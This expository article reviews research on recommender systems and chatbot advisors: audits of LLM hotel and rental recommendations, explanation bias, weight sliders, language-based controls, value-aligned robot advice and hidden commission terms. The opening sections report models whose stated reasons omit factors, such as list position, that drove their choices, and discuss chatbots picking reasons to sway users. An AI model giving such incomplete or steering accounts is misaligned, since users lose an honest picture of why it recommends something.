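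### Reasons that leave out part of the cause

Chatbots usually justify a recommendation with a sentence or two of reasons instead of weights. In the hotel audit, each model wrote a reason of this kind after making its choice. The researchers searched 35,223 of these reasons for mentions of each attribute. For each model, they ranked the attributes once by how often they appeared in the reasons and once by how much they had influenced the choices. The two rankings were fairly similar, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85.

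The largest gaps involved factors that influenced the models' choices but rarely appeared in their stated reasons. List position accounted for 4.1% of the total influence on choices, but no more than 0.7% of the reasons mentioned it. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4% and was also rarely mentioned. One model mentioned whether the hotel belonged to a chain in 55% of its reasons, although this accounted for only 2.0% of the influence on choices. That comparison may overstate the mismatch, because the 2.0% is an average over twelve models, and a model may mention a chain just to describe the hotel.

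The omission of list position is more serious. A traveller who reads that a hotel has "an excellent rating at a fair price" may be reading an accurate account of two things that influenced the choice, but she can't learn from it that the model might have picked a different hotel if the list had been in another order. Kuhl and Bush wrote their misleading hiring explanations on purpose, but nobody asked these models to leave anything out. Making the models write the reason before the choice didn't help either, since it changed the attributes' effects by at most 0.8 points.

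### True priorities and poor picks

A model can describe its priorities truthfully and still pick badly. In Lo's audit, renters who put rent first got cheaper flats, but those flats cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable ones.

The renter's wording doesn't seem to cause this gap. Lo replaced "rent is the most important thing to me" with an exact rule to minimise rent and use the commute only to break ties within $50. The gap changed by about $3 a month, and the result was precise enough to rule out an improvement of $50. A smaller test with Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same result.

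The models may have kept giving weight to the commute despite the instruction, or they may have been unable to reliably find the cheapest flats in a long list. To test the second explanation, Lo gave GPT-5.6 Luna the exact rule and lists of different lengths that contained only suitable flats. The third column below gives the rate for five flats picked at random.

| Flats in the list | Answers that included the cheapest flat | Expected from random picks | Rent above the five cheapest |
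|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7% | 50% | $111 |
| 20 | 72.4% | 25% | $356 |
| 40 | 57.1% | 12.5% | $465 |
| 80 | 53.5% | 6.25% | $419 |

The model did much better than chance at every length, but with 80 flats it missed the cheapest one almost half the time. This suggests that it has difficulty with long lists, but a longer list also contains more well-located flats, which a model with a hidden preference for short commutes might choose instead. The rent gap is also bound to be small with ten flats, since five of them are the five cheapest. Lo doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

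An ordinary "sort by rent" button would have found the cheapest flats every time. Lo also tried using code to remove all unsuitable flats before the model ranked the rest, but this reduced the average rent gap across renters with all kinds of priorities only from $498 to $467. The dollar amounts probably don't apply to a typical renter, because the median flat in the sample cost more than about 87% of recent unsubsidised lettings in the city.

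### Reasons that persuade without being faithful

Unfaithful reasons can do harm because people respond even to reasons that have no connection with how a system made its choice. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, the explanations were lists or short texts about what reviewers had liked and disliked in a film, and were not presented as the system's reasons for recommending it. A neutral explanation had two good points and two bad ones, while a slanted one had three or four of one kind and one or none of the other.

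For each choice, an algorithm had predicted which of three films the participant would like best and least. The table shows the share of participants who chose each film, grouped by how the researchers had slanted its explanation.

| Predicted liking | Neutral explanation | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Middle | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Worst | 32% | 38% | 21% |

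People in the study chose the worst film with a favourable explanation about as often as the best film with an unfavourable one. Most changes from the neutral condition were small, and each figure has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points. The difference between favourable and unfavourable explanations is more convincing, and was largest for the worst film, at 17 points.

The points all came from people's readings of real reviews, so selecting which ones to show was enough to change people's picks. A chatbot could do the same by mentioning flat A's new kitchen and leaving out its commute. The changed picks weren't necessarily worse, though, since the algorithm only predicted what people would like.

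The same reason can also support opposite recommendations. For each dilemma in their study of chatbot advisors, Park and colleagues wrote four replies by combining two possible decisions with two values. One advisor could tell a woman who cares most about family to turn down a promotion to spend time with her children, and another could tell her to accept it because the money would help her look after them. Participants chose the advisor that shared only their values 10.1 percentage points more often than the one that shared only the decision those values favoured. But the researchers had paired the decisions with the reasons, so none of the advisors had reached its decision from its reasons.

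Participants cared more about the decision itself when they imagined giving the advisors new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf. Their preferences shifted by 12.9 points from the advisor that shared only their values towards the one that matched both their values and their decision. The share who wanted none of the three advisors rose from 12% when the task was to give advice to 38% when it was to act for them.

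A recommender that has learned a user's priorities can choose reasons that fit them. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) inferred the decision criteria of 167 participants and varied how closely an AI's explanations matched those criteria in three decision tasks. Closer matches made people agree with the AI's advice more often in an objective task and a subjective one. In a high-stakes task, closer matches mainly improved people's ratings without improving their decisions.

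This is a particular danger for a renter who has told a chatbot she cares about her commute. The chatbot could recommend flat A because it is cheap, then justify the choice by mentioning the direct train to her office. The train may well exist, and she would have no sign that the commute had counted for little. Yang and colleagues also found that closer matches reduced the differences in how easily explanations swayed participants, so a person's usual scepticism may offer less protection. Participants considered inaccurate matched explanations much less acceptable in the high-stakes task than in the subjective one, but they broadly expected systems to disclose this kind of manipulation.

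## Letting users change the weights

A renter who learns that a housing site favours low rents still has to correct for that herself each time she considers a flat. If the site let her change its weights, it could rerank the flats, and she would no longer have to judge how much to correct each recommendation.

### How a slider works

The site displays its weights, 70% for price and 30% for commute, with a slider for each. When the renter drags the price slider down, the commute weight rises so that the two still sum to 100%. The site rescores every flat and reorders the list, and she sees which flats have moved up. *Blended Recommending* (2015) describes a film recommender, MyMovieMixer, that works this way. Users choose criteria and weight them, and the ranked list updates immediately.

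With the cheap, distant flat A, the closer flat B and the expensive flat C next door to the office, she would see this:

| Price weight | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C | First in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 4.1 | A |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 4.8 | A |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | B |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 | B |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 | C |

Flat B comes first at any price weight between 0.25 and about 0.56. The renter's own weight is 0.4, so she could be off by 0.15 in either direction and still get the right flat. She can look at the rents and commutes of the flats that rise to the top, so she doesn't need to do arithmetic or know the site's scale. She may also see flats that the site had ranked too low for her to notice.

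She could easily stop too soon, though. If she starts from the site's 0.7 and moves the slider to 0.6, flat A stays first, and she may conclude that her priorities make no difference. People who start from a suggested figure often adjust too little, as listeners did with estimates from advisers who had a conflict of interest. The site could avoid this by asking for her priorities before showing its own weights.

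### Seeing the weights and controlling them

A slider both shows users a weight and lets them change it, so an experiment has to separate the two to find out which one helps. *TasteWeights* (Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2012) began to do this with a music recommender. Its screen had three columns: the bands a user had liked on Facebook, the sources of recommendations (Wikipedia articles, Facebook friends and Twitter experts), and the recommended bands. Lines connected related items across the columns. Raising the slider for Pink Floyd increased the weight of a Wikipedia category for English rock groups, which raised the Beatles and Radiohead in the recommendations.

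The 32 participants adjusted three versions of the system. In one, they saw only their own bands. In another, they could also adjust the sources, but they didn't see the recommendations change. In the third, they used the full screen and saw everything. They later rated, in random order, the top 15 bands from each of these versions and from six versions they could not adjust.

The full screen scored highest, about a quarter above the best version without sliders, on a measure that gave most weight to the bands at the top of the list. Bostandjiev and colleagues admit that the comparison is unfair, because participants could watch the list while they adjusted it. Participants could have moved the sliders until bands they already loved came up, then rated those bands highly. This would be less of a problem for a renter, who is partly looking for a flat she likes on sight. The researchers don't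 report whether the full screen did significantly better than adjusting without seeing the results.

Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues more cleanly separated what users could see from what they could control in *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (2012). They split a version of the same system into two stages and assigned 267 Facebook users to different versions of each stage. In the first stage, participants adjusted the weights of either their own bands or their friends, or skipped the stage. In the second, they saw ten recommendations, either as a plain list or in a graph that connected each one to their friends and bands.

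Both the graph and the controls made the system easier to understand, according to participants' questionnaires, and the two effects added up. People who understood the system better also felt more in control, thought more highly of the recommendations and were more satisfied. The effect of the controls on the recommendations themselves was much smaller:

| What participants could adjust | Reported understanding, compared with no control | Time spent inspecting the recommendations | Average rating of the bands (of 5) |
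|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 3.27 |
| Their own bands | +0.39 standard deviations (not quite significant) | 11 seconds less | 3.15 |
| Their friends | +0.58 standard deviations | 23 seconds less | 3.38 |

Adjusting the weights changed the average rating by only about 0.12 stars, upwards for friends and downwards for bands. People who set weights also spent less time looking at the results. This may be because they had already spent time on the controls, but a renter who trusts a list because she helped make it may also check it less carefully.

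Participants who saw the graph spent about 7 seconds longer on the recommendations and recognised more of the bands, perhaps because a friend's name reminded them where they had heard one. Giving participants control did not have this benefit. Neither music experiment used a recommender that was biased against its users, so neither shows whether sliders help people counteract a bias.

More recent work also relies mostly on users' impressions. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), participants rated their sense of control at 4.51 for a prototype with explanations and settings, compared with 2.77 for their usual recommenders. They also compared disclosure with and without control. One participant preferred knowing to being "in the dark", even if the information was frightening. Another warned that users would become more frustrated if a platform promised control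 and then performed poorly.

### Control and acceptance

People may accept a recommender more readily just because they can change something about it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with forecasts. In the first of three studies, 288 participants used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

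One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model, and a third could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. A fourth saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify it, and they made better forecasts as a result. In the second study, the amount they could change hardly mattered. In the third, people who could modify the model were more satisfied, more likely to believe it was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again.

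This is good evidence of acceptance but tells us little about calibration. The model was better than most people at the task, so almost anything that made them use it more would have improved their forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse, and they found that limiting the adjustments improved forecasts in the long run. If a recommender serves its owner, the same increase in acceptance would leave users worse off.

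A company that wants to keep its bias could use the finding that a little control is enough. Suppose the housing site offers a price slider that runs only from 0.6 to 0.8, and flat A ranks above flat B at every setting. If renters respond as the forecasters did, they will be nearly as happy with this slider as with one that runs from 0 to 1.

### Stating a priority in words

Renters may find it easier to type "I want to live near my office" than to move a slider. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a way for ordinary recommenders to respond to such requests. Most large recommenders already add up weighted signals, such as the chances that a user will like an item or comment on it. The researchers add one more term:

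new score = old score + control weight × how well the item fits the request

A language model rates how well a sample of items fits various requests, and a smaller, faster model learns to reproduce those ratings. The request can then affect which items the recommender retrieves from its whole stock and how it orders them. If a rental site never retrieves the right flat, reordering the results can't help the renter find it.

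A stated priority therefore becomes one weight among others, and somebody has to decide how large it is. Suppose the housing site keeps its old score and rates how well each flat fits the request by its commute, so that A gets 3 and B gets 8. With a control weight of 0.2, flat A still wins:

flat A: 7.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8

flat B: 5.9 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.5

B comes first only if the control weight exceeds 0.26. Below that, the site has taken her request into account and still recommends the wrong flat. Carroll and colleagues note that a platform could let users set the control weight themselves. (In their own experiments they combined rankings instead of raw scores, because this worked better.)

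Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the system. They felt more in control and more satisfied than with traditional controls, and their engagement did not fall. The study was small, and users have little reason to suspect that a film recommender is serving someone else's interests. Users can make similar requests to a chatbot, but the models in Lo's audit still missed the cheapest flats even though they responded to a renter's priority.

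Platforms already offer cruder controls, such as "See less often" buttons and switches for particular genres. Carroll and colleagues cite research which found that people rarely use these controls, that the controls often don't work, and that users still feel they have little say.

People do sometimes use settings. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day trial of a user-controlled recommender in which participants changed settings 248 times and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 on average. They clicked more on standard personalised recommendations than on a more diverse ranking, but valued being able to choose the diverse one. People who join such a trial are probably keener on settings than most renters, and the satisfaction score has no comparison group.

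### When the recommender learns the user's weights

A recommender could infer the weights from a user's choices so that she doesn't have to set them. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether this helps. Students played a simulated mission in which a soldier searches 40 sites for gunmen. Before each site, they saw the estimated chance of a threat and a recommendation on whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds. If the soldier went in without it and a gunman was there, the soldier lost health.

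The recommender scored each action with two weights, one for health and one for time, as the housing site does with price and commute. In one version, it assumed the participant's weights matched its own. In another, it learned the participant's weights but kept using its own to make recommendations. In the third, it learned and adopted the participant's weights. Each participant played one mission with each version.

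To learn the weights, the recommender used a model of when people follow advice:

chance of following = trust + (1 − trust) × chance of choosing that action unaided

Only the last part depends on the person's weights. If her trust is 0.9, she will follow a recommendation 98% of the time when she had an 80% chance of choosing that action anyway, and 92% of the time when she had only a 20% chance. Her acceptance reveals very little about what she wants. A rejection is far more informative because it is four times as likely in the second case (8% compared with 2%). A renter who follows every suggestion from a biased site would give it almost no information about her preferences.

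In the first of two experiments, which had 30 participants, the recommender began with an estimate of people's weights based on earlier players. In the second, which had 24, it began with no such information.

| | Assumed shared weights | Learned weights, kept its own | Learned and adopted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: recommendations followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Experiment 1: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
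| Experiment 1: performance (of 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Experiment 2: recommendations followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Experiment 2: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Experiment 2: performance (of 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting the participant's weights raised trust and agreement only in the second experiment. In the first, the recommender's weights were probably already close to most participants', since nearly everyone cared more about health than time. These participants even said they were less willing to rely on the version that adapted than on the one that assumed they shared its weights. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive version's small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable.

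Performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, although the researchers scored it by the priorities each participant had stated beforehand. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the same researchers report the second experiment again and offer an explanation. Participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted much the same whatever the recommender advised. The version that adapted learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. Agreement rose from about 28 sites to 36, but performance did not clearly improve. A renter who can't see all the flats depends more on the recommender, so adapting to her weights could improve her choices more.

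Bhat and colleagues also simulated missions with different levels of danger. A mismatch in weights reduced the simulated users' trust a lot when threats were common, but little when they were rare, largely because trust in their model falls when another action would have turned out better. But even a recommender with the same weights as its user could lose trust. When both were extremely cautious, the recommender kept advising users to send in the armoured robot. There was usually no gunman, so the advice looked wrong afterwards.

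### When users don't know what to change

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that most work on user control assumes people know which adjustment to make. Some users know only that the recommendations feel wrong. A renter with sliders for price, commute, size, noise and light may not be able to tell which one caused a disappointing list.

The recommender could show a user which of its estimates of her priorities are least certain. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tried this with a robot arm that learns to carry a mug when a person guides it through the movement. If the person moves the mug past a laptop at a different distance each time, it's unclear whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Their method looks for attributes that vary a lot between demonstrations, then names one and asks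 for more demonstrations with that attribute in mind.

In the user study, 12 people each gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, first showed how it would currently move, or named the attribute it was unsure about. The researchers chose that attribute, so the explanation was always correct.

The robot's learned weights improved after it named the attribute and got slightly worse in the other two conditions. But the researchers had also programmed the robot to give an attribute extra weight, after naming it, when interpreting the new demonstrations. Without this adjustment, the demonstrations in the naming condition made the weights slightly worse too. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation may have helped mainly by giving the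 robot information about what the person was attending to.

The explanations did direct people's attention. Most participants said they had emphasised the attribute named in the explanation, while those who had watched the robot move often misjudged which attribute it had failed to understand. Mental and physical workload was about the same in every condition. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

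A housing site could ask a renter, "We can't tell how much you mind a long commute. Would you rather have flat A or flat B?" She could answer without knowing any weights. But such a question addresses a gap in what the site knows about her, and it would not reveal a weight that the site has set for its own benefit.

### Biases that no slider controls

A site may leave its most profitable weight off the panel. Suppose the renter sets the sliders to her true priorities, 0.4 and 0.6, so that flat B scores 6.8 and flat A scores 5.4. If the site secretly adds 1.6 points to flat A because its landlord pays commission, flat A scores 7.0 and stays first. She has more reason to accept flat A than before, because she believes the ranking follows her own weights.

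Sliders let her catch some hidden terms. If she sets commute to 100%, the flats should appear in exact order of travel time. If a flat 30 minutes away ranks above one 25 minutes away, something that isn't on the panel must be affecting the order. A static display of the weights allows a similar test only if it comes with the scores. The slider test would miss a company that removes the commission term only at extreme settings or drops flats before ranking them.

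Companies also have little reason to offer a slider for commission, since almost every renter would set it to zero. They could offer the other sliders and still protect their income. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms typically choose their weights by testing different versions on different users. A company that chose its control weight this way to maximize bookings would give users' requests only the amount of influence that produced the most bookings.

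In lending and hiring, the people harmed by a recommender's bias usually can't change its weights. A loan applicant has the strongest reason to change the weight on gender but never sees the controls. The loan officer could leave that weight as it is, or even raise it. If she set it to zero, the recommender might still score women lower based on the university they attended.
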